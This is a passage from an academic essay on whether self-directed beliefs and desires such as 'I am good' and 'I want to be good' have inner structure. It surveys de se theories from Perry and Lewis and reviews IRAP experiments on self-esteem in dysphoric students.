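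- m(a and b together) = m(a) + m(b)

These conditions make it meaningful to say that one thing weighs twice as much as another, because the ratio is the same in kilograms and in pounds. It is not meaningful to say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C, because that ratio depends on the scale. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

Matthews thinks philosophers have made a similar mistake about belief. The sentence "Ruth believes that she is good" relates a person to a proposition, and the proposition seems to have parts, so they conclude that Ruth's mind contains a relation to something with parts. He calls this the "reading off method". The proposition's parts may instead be like the Celsius ratio, a feature of the scale that corresponds to nothing in what we are measuring. The view also offers a simple account of how Ruth's belief that she is good differs from her desire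 to be good. The same proposition can index a belief or a desire, just as the number 60 can give a weight in kilograms or a temperature in degrees.

The analogy with measurement is weakest when we ask which features of propositions carry over to beliefs. We can compare objects on a balance and prove which features of the numbers carry over to the objects, but nobody has an equally clear account of the relations among beliefs that propositions preserve. Entailment is a plausible candidate, since people who believe that Ruth is good and tired usually also believe that she is good. But a defender of inner sentences will say that shared parts carry over too, and point to systematicity as evidence. The measurement view gives us a good reason not to infer the structure of a belief from the grammar of a report. To know whether Ruth's belief has parts, we would still have to find out which features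 of propositions carry over to beliefs.

### One map instead of many sentences

Frank Ramsey wrote in 1929 that a basic kind of belief is "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson later defended the idea as an alternative to the language of thought. A town map shows that the church is north of the station, that the station is south of the church, and how far both are from the river, but it doesn't contain a definite number of statements. If someone moves the church on the map, its distance from everything else changes at the same time. Beliefs seem to change in a similar way. When Ruth learns that her brother cheated a friend, she may at once think differently about his promises, his friends and her own judgment. On the map view, she need not change each opinion separately.

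On the map theory, there is no separate sentence for each belief, but beliefs can still have inner structure. As the Internet Encyclopedia notes, philosophers such as Braddon-Mitchell, Jackson and Elisabeth Camp argue that maps, too, can be compositional. A church symbol means the same wherever it appears, and its position shows where the church is. If Ruth has a map of the people she knows, with a marker for each person and a colour for goodness, her own marker and its colour are reusable parts.

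Maps may not suit everything people believe. Ruth's plan to keep her promises relied on the general belief that good people keep theirs. A map of her acquaintances could mark every good person on it as a promise-keeper, but this would leave out the people she hasn't met. Negation is easier to show, since one colour could mean that a person is good and another that she isn't, or the map could be complete, so that a missing symbol means the thing is absent. Camp argues that with conventions like these maps can express much more than one might think, although general statements remain difficult. Someone who accepts this could hold that people use maps for most purposes and something more like sentences for the rest.

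Maps can account for wanting if it is an attitude. A town planner can have one map of the streets as they are and another of the streets as she would like them to be. Ruth could also have two maps, with her own marker in the colour for good on the second. Her belief that she wants to be good is harder to account for, because the map of how things are would have to show her wanting something. It could have a small inset in which she is good, and a line joining the inset to her marker to show that she wants this. The inset would then do the same job as the node N in the labelled network and the inner clause in WANT(SELF, GOOD(SELF)).

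A map can also contain more than its owner believes. The people of Königsberg knew where their city's seven bridges were, but until Leonhard Euler proved it in the 1730s, they didn't know that nobody could walk across each bridge exactly once. That fact follows from the layout of the bridges, so a map theorist can't say that people believe everything that follows from their maps. She has to say which consequences count as beliefs, perhaps those that a person can use without working them out.

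### Beliefs as sets of possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis describe the whole of what a person believes without using any format at all. Let S be the set of possible worlds that are compatible with everything Ruth believes. She believes a proposition if it is true in all of them. If G is the set of worlds in which she is good and W the set in which she wants to be good, then

- she believes that she is good if S ⊆ G
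- she believes that she wants to be good if S ⊆ W.

(Lewis modified this for beliefs about oneself, replacing worlds with individuals in worlds.) Neither condition mentions a stored item for the belief. Stalnaker connects S with behaviour by defining belief and desire together. Roughly, to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Whether Ruth wants to be good therefore depends on what she would do to become good, given what she believes, and not on S alone.

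The main objection to the possible-worlds account is that it can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same worlds. Ruth records her lies in a diary, and believes from her count that she told 91 in a week. When her brother asks whether she might have told the same number every day, she says no, because she thinks 91 is a prime number. In fact 91 is 7 times 13, so the possible worlds in which she told 91 lies are the same as those in which she told 7 times 13 lies. The account treats these as one proposition, so if she believes that she told 91 lies, she also believes that she told 7 times 13 lies. Yet she would accept "I told 91 lies" and reject "I told 7 times 13 lies".

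Stalnaker answers that Ruth's ignorance is about words. She doesn't realise that "7 times 13" and "91" stand for the same number, and there are possible worlds in which they don't, because people there use the numerals differently. This explains why she accepts one sentence and rejects the other. But it seems to describe the wrong mistake. Ruth knows how English speakers use numerals, so a dictionary wouldn't help her, but doing the arithmetic would.

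Stalnaker and Lewis also suggest that a person can have more than one belief state. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street and a nearby railroad were parallel, but also that one ran north to south and the other east to west. No possible world fits all of these beliefs, so a single S would be empty and he would have believed everything. With two sets, each consistent, he could use one when he thought about the street and the other when he thought about the railroad. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that without stored representations this only restates the inconsistency, whereas separate stores would explain it. Having several sets also can't account for Ruth's belief that 91 is prime, because that belief is false in every world and no consistent set can include it.

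Sets of worlds can easily represent the difference between being good and wanting to be good, so the diary is better evidence for structure. The diary suggests that how Ruth thinks of a number makes a difference to what she believes about herself. A theorist could locate that difference in the proposition, in her brain, or in both.

### Whether attitudes are relations to propositions

Each of these theories can keep the formula B(r, p), in which believing relates Ruth to a proposition. Russell's *multiple relation theory*, the view behind his example of Othello, removes the proposition. Writing J for judging, d for Desdemona, L for loving and c for Cassio, Othello's judgment is

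J(o, d, L, c).

Ruth's judgment that she is good would be J(r, r, G), where she appears once as the judge and once as the person the judgment is about. Judging has four places in Othello's case and three in Ruth's, so it can't be a relation with a fixed number of places. The theory also has to explain why J(o, d, L, c) means that Desdemona loves Cassio and not that he loves her. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected in 1913 that the theory must also rule out judging nonsense. Nobody can judge that goodness Ruths, but a list of Ruth and goodness doesn't rule that out. Russell abandoned the book he was writing on the subject.

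"I want to be good" is a harder case if it expresses a belief. Ruth's judgment would be J(r, r, D, r, G), where desiring is one of the things she judges about. But desiring also has to connect her with being good, since that is what she judges. Nothing connects them if desiring is only an item in the list, but if it actually connects them, she does want to be good and her judgment can't be false, whereas Martin's is false. Even so, Russell never became comfortable with propositions, and in 1918 he called them "curious shadowy things".

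In Prior's puzzle, Cardinal Bellarmine fears that the earth moves but doesn't fear any proposition. Similarly, Ruth wants to be good but doesn't want a proposition. Replacing the proposition with something else, such as a mental sentence, doesn't help, because she doesn't want one of those either. Prior proposed treating "believes that" as a unit. In "Ruth believes that she is good", it joins the name "Ruth" to the sentence "she is good", so "that she is good" doesn't name anything. But to say that Ruth and her brother believe something in common, we then need an unusual kind of "something" that doesn't range over objects.

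Buchanan and Grzankowski (2019), in *Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes*, offer a less drastic solution. They accept that attitudes relate people to propositions, but deny that attitudes are normally about propositions or directed at them. If Ruth fears that she is not good, her fear is about herself. A logician with a strange phobia might fear the proposition itself, the way other people fear a growling dog, even while being certain that Ruth is good.

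They argue that the two states require a person to represent different things. Someone who fears that Ruth is not good has to represent Ruth as not being good, while someone who fears the proposition that Ruth is not good only has to represent the proposition. Countless other relations to propositions aren't attitudes. Someone standing two feet from a notebook that contains the French for "pugs snore" is related to the proposition that pugs snore, but nobody would call that a belief. In an attitude, the proposition is the content, and we use it to keep track of how the person represents things as being.

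Many kinds of object could serve that purpose. One could use the pair ⟨r, G⟩ and say that a believer represents the first item as having the second, or use ⟨G, r⟩ and say that she represents the second as having the first. Buchanan and Grzankowski see no good reason to prefer either, so they define propositions by what the candidates have in common. On their definition, two mental states have the same propositional content if and only if they represent the same things in exactly the same way. They compare this with defining directions by saying that two lines have the same direction if and only if they are parallel. Parallel lines can share a direction even if the direction has no parts, and they argue that a proposition needn't have parts either, even if the mental states do. On their view, the order of r and G in the notation isn't evidence of how Ruth's brain is organised.

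## Whether the self has to be a part of the belief

Ruth appears twice in B(r, p), the formula for her belief that she is good. She is the believer, r, and the belief is also about her, since p is the proposition that Ruth is good. The inner sentence GOOD(SELF) also has a word for her. The belief needs a believer, but it is less obvious that it needs a part that stands for her.

A *de se* attitude is an attitude about oneself as oneself, the kind people express with "I". On one account, a de se belief contains a special representation of the believer. On another, it contains no representation of her, because believing is itself a relation between her and the properties she thinks she has. Sceptics deny that de se attitudes raise any special problem.

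### Why a name is not enough

In the 1960s, Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that nothing can replace the "he" in "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire". A man who has not heard that he is the magazine's new editor may know that he himself is a millionaire without knowing that the editor is one.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack and tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap, until Perry realised that the shopper was himself. He stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart. He had come to believe something that he would express as "I am making a mess", but it is hard to say which proposition this is:

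- A name doesn't work. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. If he had believed that he was Charles de Gaulle, "De Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well.
- A description has the same problem, and it may not even fit him. He might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, having forgotten that he had shaved and gone to the A & P.
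- A belief about the man himself, however he thinks of him, isn't enough either. Perry could have seen his own reflection, taken it for another shopper and truly said "He is making a mess". He would then have walked faster.

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagines two gods who know every proposition that is true in their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If they found out, they would know more than before, even though they already knew every true proposition.

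Someone could reply that there is a proposition the gods don't know. Perhaps a second possible world is exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places, and neither god knows which of the two he lives in. Lewis answers that telling them wouldn't help, because a god who has ruled out the second world still doesn't know which of the two mountains in the first he lives on.

Stories about gods are a weak basis for a theory of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) points out that more ordinary cases can support the same conclusion. Two hikers, John and David, both believe that a bear is attacking John. John curls up in a ball, while David runs for help. They agree about what is happening but act differently, apparently because only John believes "the bear is attacking me."

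Desires show the same pattern. If one person wants to lead and another wants to follow him, they both want the first to lead and the second to follow, but each wants something different for himself. Ruth and her brother may both want Ruth to be good, but he acts on this by nagging her and she by apologising to people.

### A symbol for oneself

Perry's solution is to distinguish what a person believes from the *belief state* in which she believes it. All the considerate shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, which leads them to look in their carts. But each of them believes something about a different person. Similarly, if Ruth and her brother each think "I am good", they are in the same state and believe different things. Lewis describes Perry's belief states with a function from the thinker to a pair, consisting of a person and a property:

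f(x) = ⟨x, G⟩, so f(r) = ⟨r, G⟩ and f(b) = ⟨b, G⟩.

The function helps to explain what Ruth does, and the pair ⟨r, G⟩ determines whether she is right.

Perry's theory doesn't require the belief state to have parts, but it is natural to think of the state as an inner sentence with a symbol for the thinker, such as GOOD(SELF). SELF can't be just any symbol that stands for the thinker, since Perry's idea of the man in the mirror also stood for Perry. In his later work, a notion is a *self-notion* because it collects information from sources that normally tell a person only about herself, such as feeling hungry, and guides actions that normally affect her own body, such as scratching an itch.

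François Recanati develops a similar idea with mental files, each like a folder of information about one thing. If Ruth feels cold, that information goes straight into her self-file. If she reads that someone called Ruth won a prize, it goes there only if she takes that Ruth to be herself. Someone with amnesia can have a second file on herself without knowing it, and may later discover that the two files are about the same person.

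SELF also needn't work like the English word "I". People who hear "I" have to know who is speaking to know whom it refers to, but Ruth's brain doesn't have to work out whom SELF refers to, because the symbol always stands for Ruth. Ball argues in *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts* that a computational theory of mind leaves no room for indexical thoughts, which contain something like "I" or "now". If he is right, SELF is more like a private name with an unusual role, and GOOD(SELF) is built just like GOOD(BROTHER).

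### A property with no subject

Lewis instead leaves the subject out of what Ruth believes. On his account, believing is *self-ascribing* a property, which means taking oneself to have it. The content of Ruth's belief is just the property of being good, which she self-ascribes. Beliefs about the world work the same way. If she believes that a certain glue dissolves in acetone, she self-ascribes the property of living in a world where it does.

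Let S be the set of possible individuals who, as far as Ruth's beliefs go, might be her. She believes that she is good if every member of S is good. The corresponding set for each of the two gods contains both gods in a single world, so neither can work out which god he is by learning more facts about that world.

Lewis's account explains how two people can believe the same thing when only one of them is right. Another of Perry's characters, a madman called Heimson, believes himself to be David Hume. Hume also believed himself to be Hume, and he was right. If they believed the same proposition, they would both be right or both be wrong, since they live in the same world. On Lewis's account, both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it.

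Lewis extends this to desires, such as wanting to be healthy, wealthy and wise. Ruth's desire to be good, like her belief that she is good, is then a relation between her and the property of being good. Lewis also says he might want to be a poached egg. He thinks there is no possible world in which he is one, so if the object of his desire were a proposition, he would be wanting something impossible. On his account, the object is instead the property of being a poached egg, which many eggs have.

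He also thinks that decisions depend on such desires. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in a library. He may be at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in the Widener Library at Harvard, where it is up, and he knows that another amnesiac is lost in the other library. Lingens may be either man, and each man may go up or down, which makes eight cases but only four kinds of world. If both men go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one at Harvard doesn't. This is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Harvard, although the world is the same. A ranking of whole worlds therefore can't represent his desire to be the one who gets out.

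Holton (2005) separates two steps in Lewis's account. Lewis moves the self from the content into the attitude, and replaces propositions with properties. Lewis spends more time on the second step, but the first matters as much, because a property such as goodness isn't tied to any particular person.

Lewis's theory is about contents, so it leaves open what is in Ruth's brain. He does advise people who believe in a language of thought to allow predicates and incomplete sentences as objects of belief. If they take his advice, Ruth's thoughts could look like the right-hand column here:

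| Thought | With a self-symbol | By self-ascription |
|---|---|---|
| I am good | Belief: GOOD(SELF) | Belief: GOOD |
| I want to be good | Desire: GOOD(SELF) | Desire: GOOD |
| I believe that I want to be good | Belief: WANT(SELF, GOOD(SELF)) | Belief: WANT-TO-BE(GOOD) |
| My brother is good | Belief: GOOD(BROTHER) | Belief: HAS-A-BROTHER-WHO-IS(GOOD) |

The last row is the oddest. For Lewis, Ruth's opinion of her brother is really a belief about herself, that she has a brother who is good. More generally, she ascribes a property X to a person under a description Z if

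1. she bears the relation Z to that person and nobody else, and
2. she self-ascribes bearing Z to exactly one thing, which has X.

This explains the mirror case. Perry ascribed making a mess to Perry, under the description "the man I am pointing at", but he did not self-ascribe it.

Agreement is harder to explain. If Ruth believes that she is good and her brother agrees, there seems to be something that they both believe. On Lewis's account, she self-ascribes being good and he self-ascribes having a good sister, so their beliefs have different contents. But if her brother thinks "I am good", his belief has the same content as hers, and he isn't agreeing with her. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Muhammad Ali says "I am the greatest" but does not want his listeners to conclude that they are the greatest. Some defenders of Lewis reply that a listener "recentres" what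 she hears, translating it into a belief from her own point of view.

In *First-Person Propositions*, Caie and Ninan (2025) argue that this problem is worse than philosophers had realised. They show that if contents are properties, then in many cases a person can't know of any content that believing it would mean agreeing with someone else. Some beliefs would then be impossible to communicate, which they think is false. Their argument assumes perfectly logical thinkers, some of whom don't know who they are, so it doesn't show that Ruth and her brother couldn't talk. But it is a good reason to doubt that people believe only properties.

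Caie and Ninan still treat self-ascription as a real psychological relation, one that holds because of a person's beliefs in propositions. Perry's theory can also easily explain how Ruth and her brother agree, since both believe the pair ⟨r, G⟩. Lewis admits that Perry's theory works as well as his own but doubts that its extra complexity has any benefit. A simple account of agreement seems to be one benefit.

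### The unspoken subject of "to be good"

In "I want to be good", the phrase "to be good" has no spoken subject. Linguists commonly hold that it has a silent one, which they call PRO, and that PRO here refers to the person who wants. This reference seems to be specifically de se.

Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, retells Castañeda's story of a soldier who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory. Suppose the soldier later reads an article about the hero and feels sure that the man will get a medal. Compare two reports:

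- The soldier expects that he will get a medal.
- The soldier expects to get a medal.

The first can be true because "he" can refer to the hero in the article, who is in fact the soldier. The second is false because the soldier expects nothing for himself. Jerry Morgan pointed out this kind of contrast in 1970. In 1989, Gennaro Chierchia explained it by proposing that a phrase such as "to get a medal" stands for a property, much as in Lewis's theory, rather than a complete proposition.

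Suppose that Ruth loses her memory and finds the diary in which she used to record her lies. It has no name in it, so she doesn't realize that she wrote it. She is appalled, and wants the woman who wrote it to be good. "Ruth wants that woman to be good" is true, and that woman is Ruth, but "Ruth wants to be good" may be false, because she may not be thinking about her own conduct. The same contrast appears with other verbs. For example, "Ruth claims to be good" is true only if she claims it of herself as herself.

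This is good evidence that English distinguishes de se desires from other desires about the same person, but weaker evidence about how people represent those desires. "To be good" expresses GOOD(SELF) if PRO corresponds to a self-symbol, and only the property of being good if Chierchia is right, but speakers would use the sentence in the same situations either way. Schwarz also notes that Lewis thought his account of belief was at best very indirectly related to the meaning of belief reports. Matthews's warning against inferring the structure of a belief from the grammar of a report applies to silent words like PRO too.

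### A creature with one point of view

In *Thought without Representation* (1986), Perry gives a reason to think that some thoughts about oneself have no part that stands for the self. In his example, he sees a cup of coffee and picks it up. To do this, he has to know where the cup is relative to him, but he doesn't see himself as one of the objects in front of him. His eyes and his arm belong to the same body, so what he sees can guide his reaching without a symbol for whose cup or whose arm it is.

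Perry compares this with people who live in Z-land and know nothing of the weather anywhere else. They think "It is raining" and fetch their umbrellas. They are right if it is raining in Z-land, but they don't need a word or an idea for Z-land, because no other place comes up. He calls Z-land an *unarticulated constituent* of their thought. A creature that only gets information about the world from its own point of view could leave itself out of its thoughts in the same way.

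Leaving the self out of a belief is safer than leaving out the time. Perry notes that Rip Van Winkle woke after twenty years still in the state that he would have expressed as "I am a young man". His belief had become false because time had passed without his noticing. Ruth always remains the same person, so a mind that treats every unlabelled feeling as hers will not make this kind of mistake.

But it can go wrong when Ruth gets information about herself in a form that could be about anyone. She may see a video of herself from behind, or hear that "the woman in the red coat" was kind. She can use this information for her opinion of herself only if she identifies that woman with herself, and for that she needs a way of representing herself, such as Perry's self-notion or Recanati's self-file.

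Comparison creates a similar need. To think that she is more honest than her brother, Ruth has to put herself and him on the same scale. A theorist can still call the content a property, that of being more honest than one's brother. But a bare predicate such as HONEST is no longer enough to represent it. When she thinks that her mother wants her to be good, she needs at least a placeholder to show who is to be good:

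x's mother wants x to be good.

The placeholder x isn't a name, so this is the kind of incomplete sentence Lewis had in mind. But it gives the self a place inside the thought.

A baby can be hungry, and do something about it, without any idea of itself. But Ruth's belief that she is good probably draws on praise and criticism, how she compares with other people, and how she thinks she looks to them. Earlier, she felt bad about a harsh letter that turned out to be meant for a neighbour. She was wrong about whom it criticised, a mistake she couldn't have made if she had simply felt a pain.

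Recanati explains this difference by distinguishing judgments that identify a person from judgments that don't. Someone in a tangle of bodies may see another person's broken arm and wrongly think "I have a broken arm". If she feels pain and thinks "I am in pain", she can't be wrong about whose pain it is. On his account, the first judgment includes identifying a person, while the content of the second is only a property. Ruth's reaction to the letter, like the judgment about the arm, depends on identifying someone as herself. Her belief that she is good need not always depend on this, since she may base it partly on remembering her own motives.

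*Selfhood as Self-Representation* does not allow for unarticulated constituents. It treats self-representations as symbols with a special role in the language of thought, and regards theories that omit them as not fully committed to a language of thought, though it allows that the disagreement may be merely verbal. This seems too strict, because someone can hold that adults have a self-symbol and still think that babies reach for cups without one. A small child's wish to be good could also lack a subject at first and gain one as she learns to compare herself with other children.

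### The sceptics

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), deny that there are irreducibly de se attitudes. Ofra Magidor similarly argues that the supposed puzzles about them are cases of more general ones. People can think of one thing in two ways without realising that it is the same thing. For example, someone may believe that Clark Kent is in the room and not believe that Superman is. On the sceptics' view, Perry made the same ordinary kind of mistake when he believed that the messy shopper should stop but kept going.

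Perry's defenders can answer with the example of the two hikers. Two people who agree about Clark Kent and Superman under both names, and who want the same things, have no reason to act differently. But John and David could agree about everyone on the mountain, under every name and description, and only John would curl up.

Cappelen and Dever explain this by what each hiker can do. Both may want John to be safe and believe that he will be safer curled up, but only John can curl John up. They think a person can move directly from such beliefs and desires to an action she can perform, without also thinking that the action is *hers*.

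This may be how many actions come about. But imagine that John has forgotten that he is John. He still believes that John should curl up, and he still can, but he just looks around for John. The sceptics can say that he is thinking of himself in a way that isn't connected to his movements. That is plausible, but it implies that some other way of thinking of himself *is* connected to them, which is close to what Perry means by a self-notion. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintains that there are essential indexicals in the sense he originally intended.

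A better sceptical objection to Lewis comes from Cappelen and Dever, who argue that his new contents don't solve the problem because the solution depends entirely on self-ascription, an unexplained relation. Many people could consider the property of making a mess, but only someone who self-ascribes it checks her own cart. Lewis can reply that attitudes are whatever states play the causal roles that common-sense psychology gives them, so self-ascription is the state that makes people check their own carts. This describes the role of self-ascription without explaining how a brain carries it out.

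If the sceptics are right, Ruth's belief may simply be GOOD(RUTH), which has an ordinary name in place of a special symbol but just as much structure.

### How many parts "I am good" needs

If Ruth's belief "I am good" contains a symbol for herself, it is compositional in the same way as "My brother is good", and her mind has to bind GOOD to SELF.

With self-ascription, "I am good" could consist of GOOD alone, with nothing inside the belief to bind it to. This doesn't make it an unstructured flag, because GOOD can also occur in her thoughts about other people. It can even take part in her reasoning about promises, with no symbol for herself at any step:

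1. Desire: GOOD.
2. Belief: whoever is good keeps promises.
3. Belief: CAN(KEEP-PROMISES).
4. Intention: KEEP-PROMISES.

This reasoning requires GOOD and KEEP-PROMISES to recur, but not SELF, so it supports a reusable part for goodness more strongly than one for the self.

The two accounts may also be closer than they look. Suppose Ruth's memory records traits with a space for the person who has them, and leaves the space blank when the person is Ruth. If she can compare the blank with BROTHER, put information from the outside into it and use it inside thoughts about what her mother wants, the blank does everything SELF would do. The accounts differ about her brain only if she treats her own traits differently from other people's, for example by acting on them without first checking whose they are.

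Neither account uses the self to distinguish "I am good" from "I want to be good", because both thoughts have a self-symbol on one account and neither does on the other.

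## What experiments on people show about relations in self-evaluation

In a 2006 study, Rudi De Raedt and colleagues gave depressed people and others three tests of implicit self-esteem, including the Implicit Association Test and one that measured how much people preferred the letters in their own names. Remue and colleagues report that the two groups had similar scores on all three tests, which is puzzling because depressed people usually score much lower on self-esteem questionnaires.

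De Raedt's team suggested that the same score might reflect "I am good" in healthy people and "I want to be good" in depressed people. The suggestion draws on Tory Higgins's 1987 self-discrepancy theory, which holds that a large gap between the actual self and the ideal self makes people dejected and puts them at risk of depression. (Higgins also described an "ought" self, and linked falling short of it to anxiety.) On this theory, wanting to be good does no harm by itself. If Ruth and her mother want equally to be good, but only Ruth thinks she is far from it, then only Ruth is at risk.

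Remue and colleagues proposed in 2013 that one test can measure different things in different people because the labels "me" and "positive" don't specify how the two are related, so depressed people may read them as "I want to be good". De Houwer and colleagues apply the same idea to alcohol. In one study, people in hospital for alcoholism had a strong automatic tendency to avoid pictures or words related to alcohol, and those with the strongest tendency were more likely to relapse. That would make sense if the tendency came from "I should avoid alcohol" and not from "I want to avoid alcohol", but a test that doesn't specify the relation can't distinguish between them.

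### Responding "as if"

The Implicit Relational Assessment Procedure, or IRAP, puts the relation on the screen. Dermot Barnes-Holmes and colleagues introduced it in 2006. In the version for actual self-esteem, a participant goes through these steps:

1. An instruction tells her to respond as if she is positive and not negative.
2. "I am" or "I am not" appears at the top of the screen, with a word such as "successful" or "stupid" below it and the options "True" and "False".
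3. She presses the key for the answer that the instruction requires, whatever she believes. The keys for "True" and "False" can change places from one trial to the next.
4. If she presses the wrong key, a red X stays on the screen until she presses the other one.
5. After 24 trials, the instruction changes, and she has to respond as if she is negative and not positive.

The required answers are as follows:

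| On the screen | As if positive | As if negative |
|---|---|---|
| I am – successful | True | False |
| I am not – successful | False | True |
| I am – stupid | False | True |
| I am not – stupid | True | False |

Researchers calculate the score much like the d-score of the Implicit Association Test. In a made-up example, Ruth takes 1,500 milliseconds under the positive instruction and 1,700 under the negative one, and her times have a standard deviation of 500, so her score is 200/500 = 0.4. The version for ideal self-esteem replaces "I am" and "I am not" with "I want to be" and "I don't want to be", and is otherwise the same. According to *Implicit beliefs about ideal body image predict body image dissatisfaction*, the procedure is based on the assumption that people respond more easily when the rule agrees with what they have learned.

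The trials with "not" make a positive score harder to explain by a plain link between "self" and "good". Suppose Martin has a strong link of this kind, and it only makes him quicker to press "True" for good words and "False" for bad ones. He would be faster under the positive instruction when the screen shows "I am", but faster under the negative instruction when it shows "I am not". If the two effects were equally large, his score would be zero. A positive score therefore suggests that people's speed depends on the difference between "I am" and "I am not", and not only on whether a good word appears in a task about themselves.

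### Two studies of students

Remue and colleagues first tried both versions on students, whom they divided by a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. They called students who scored 14 or more "dysphoric", meaning that they had raised symptoms but not necessarily a diagnosis of depression. The second study, by Remue and colleagues in 2014, repeated the comparison with 35 non-dysphoric and 29 dysphoric students. It used six test blocks instead of two and added the Implicit Association Test. It also dropped words such as "happy" and "sad", which a dysphoric student might find true or false of herself because of her mood rather than her view of her own worth.

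The average IRAP scores in the two studies were:

| Year and group | "I am" | "I want to be" |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, non-dysphoric | .45 | .16 |
| 2013, dysphoric | .12 | .35 |
| 2014, non-dysphoric | .11 | .16 |
| 2014, dysphoric | .02 | .23 |

The 2013 results fitted the hypothesis closely. Non-dysphoric students scored higher on "I am" than on "I want to be", while dysphoric students scored higher on "I want to be". Dysphoric students also scored lower than non-dysphoric students on "I am" and higher on "I want to be". But the difference between the groups on "I want to be" was significant only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed test, p would have been about .10.

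In 2014, the two groups had similarly positive average scores on the Implicit Association Test (.59 for dysphoric students and .68 for the others). On the IRAP, the gap between wanting and being was larger in the dysphoric group (p = .03). This interaction is the main result and replicates the earlier one. Within the dysphoric group, the difference between .23 and .02 was clearly significant.

Much of the rest did not replicate. Non-dysphoric students no longer scored higher on "I am" than on "I want to be", and the groups no longer differed reliably on either version alone. The interaction arose because dysphoric students showed a gap between the two versions and non-dysphoric students did not. This supports Higgins's theory, which is about that gap, better than it supports the claim that depressed people have an unusually strong implicit wish to be good.

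The researchers also asked the students how far they agreed with statements such as "I am successful" and "I want to be successful". The students rated twelve words of each kind from 0 to 4, so the highest possible total was 48. Dysphoric students averaged 24 for what they were and 44 for what they wanted to be, while the others averaged 35 and 45. So the groups had similar wishes but differed in how close they thought they were to fulfilling them. These differences were far larger than any on the IRAP. Non-dysphoric students also reported a gap of about ten points between what they were and what they wanted to be, although their fast responses on the IRAP showed none.

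### The correlations that did not appear

The IRAP results alone can't show what the Implicit Association Test measures, so Remue and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. They expected scores on the association test to correlate with "I want to be" scores in dysphoric students and with "I am" scores in the others. Neither correlation was significant (.03 and .20, respectively).

The questionnaires don't support the prediction either. Among non-dysphoric students, the association test correlated at .43 with what they said they wanted to be and only at .30 with what they said they were, although the hypothesis says that in this group it should reflect what they think they are. (The two figures are too close together, in a group of 35, to count as evidence for the opposite hypothesis.)

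Unreliable measurement may have hidden a real correlation. One can split a test in half, score the odd and even trials separately, and see how well the two scores agree. On this measure the association test had a reliability of .96, but the two IRAPs had only .53 for "I am" and .45 for "I want to be". The highest correlation one can normally expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the association test and the "I want to be" IRAP, this is

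√(.96 × .45) ≈ .66.

If the true correlation among dysphoric students were .5, the observed correlation should therefore be about .5 × .66 = .33. A study with about 26 such students would then find a significant correlation less than 40 per cent of the time. So the missing correlation doesn't refute De Raedt's hypothesis, though the hypothesis did fail its most direct test.

The low reliabilities also make the IRAP's successes harder to interpret. In 2013 the reliability of the "I am" version was even lower, at .22, and that of the "I want to be" version was about the same, at .49. Among non-dysphoric students in 2014, the two versions correlated at .70. This is higher than reliabilities of .53 and .45 should allow, so chance probably inflated it. Taken at face value, it suggests that these students ranked in much the same order whether the wording was "am" or "want to be". Dysphoric students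 provide better evidence that the wording matters. Their "I am" scores correlated with what they said about their actual selves (.53), but their "I want to be" scores did not (−.06).

Many participants also can't do the task. In the 2013 study, 16 of 72 students were too slow or made too many mistakes, and in the 2014 study, 10 of 64 failed at least one version. If people who find it hard to act as if they are worthless drop out more often, the remaining sample is not representative.

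### Stored relations and supplied sentences

When a student sees "I want to be successful", the relation is already on the screen, so she doesn't have to retrieve it from memory. She may have stored the belief that she wants to be successful, or she may work it out when the sentence appears, perhaps by imagining failure and noticing that she minds. People can agree that there are fewer than 127 planets without having stored that belief. Likewise, a fast "True" to "I want to be successful" doesn't prove that the sentence, or anything with a similar structure, was already in memory.

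Everyone sees the same sentences on the screen, though, so the sentences can't explain why the gap is larger in one group. Something about the dysphoric students must distinguish being good from wanting to be good. A single unlabelled link between "self" and "good", with one strength, wouldn't explain why scores differ between the two versions. The difference would be expected if a student had GOOD(SELF) in her desire box but not in her belief box. Two labelled links would also explain it, as would dispositions to feel ashamed of failing and to doubt praise. The experiment therefore counts against the simplest associative account but doesn't favour any of the others.

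The "I want to be" version, like a questionnaire, can at best measure what students believe they want, so Martin could score high on it.

Cummins and De Houwer (2019), in *An inkblot for beliefs*, used a less direct method, the Truth Misattribution Procedure. They adapted it from a test in which people see a word or picture and then rate an unfamiliar symbol, and their reaction to the first affects their rating of the second. In the new procedure, a sentence replaces the word or picture. "Smoking causes cancer" and "smoking prevents cancer" had different effects, and so did "men are arrogant" and "men should be arrogant". The second pair resembles "I am good" and "I want to be good", because the sentences in each pair connect the same two concepts but only one describes how things are. This is good evidence that people process such relations even when the task doesn't tell them to respond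 as if a sentence were true, although they still read the relation in the sentence.

People also seem to use relations between single words without being asked to. *On the automaticity of relational stimulus processing* describes an older experiment by Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff, in which participants saw pairs of closely associated words and decided whether letters formed a word. They responded faster to a pair of opposites, such as "close" and "far", when most of the other pairs were opposites than when most were synonyms, although "close" and "far" were just as strongly linked in both lists. The relation was not stated on the screen, so participants must have known it already. But this is a relation that all English speakers know, unlike a fact about a particular person, such as whether Ruth is good or only wants to be.

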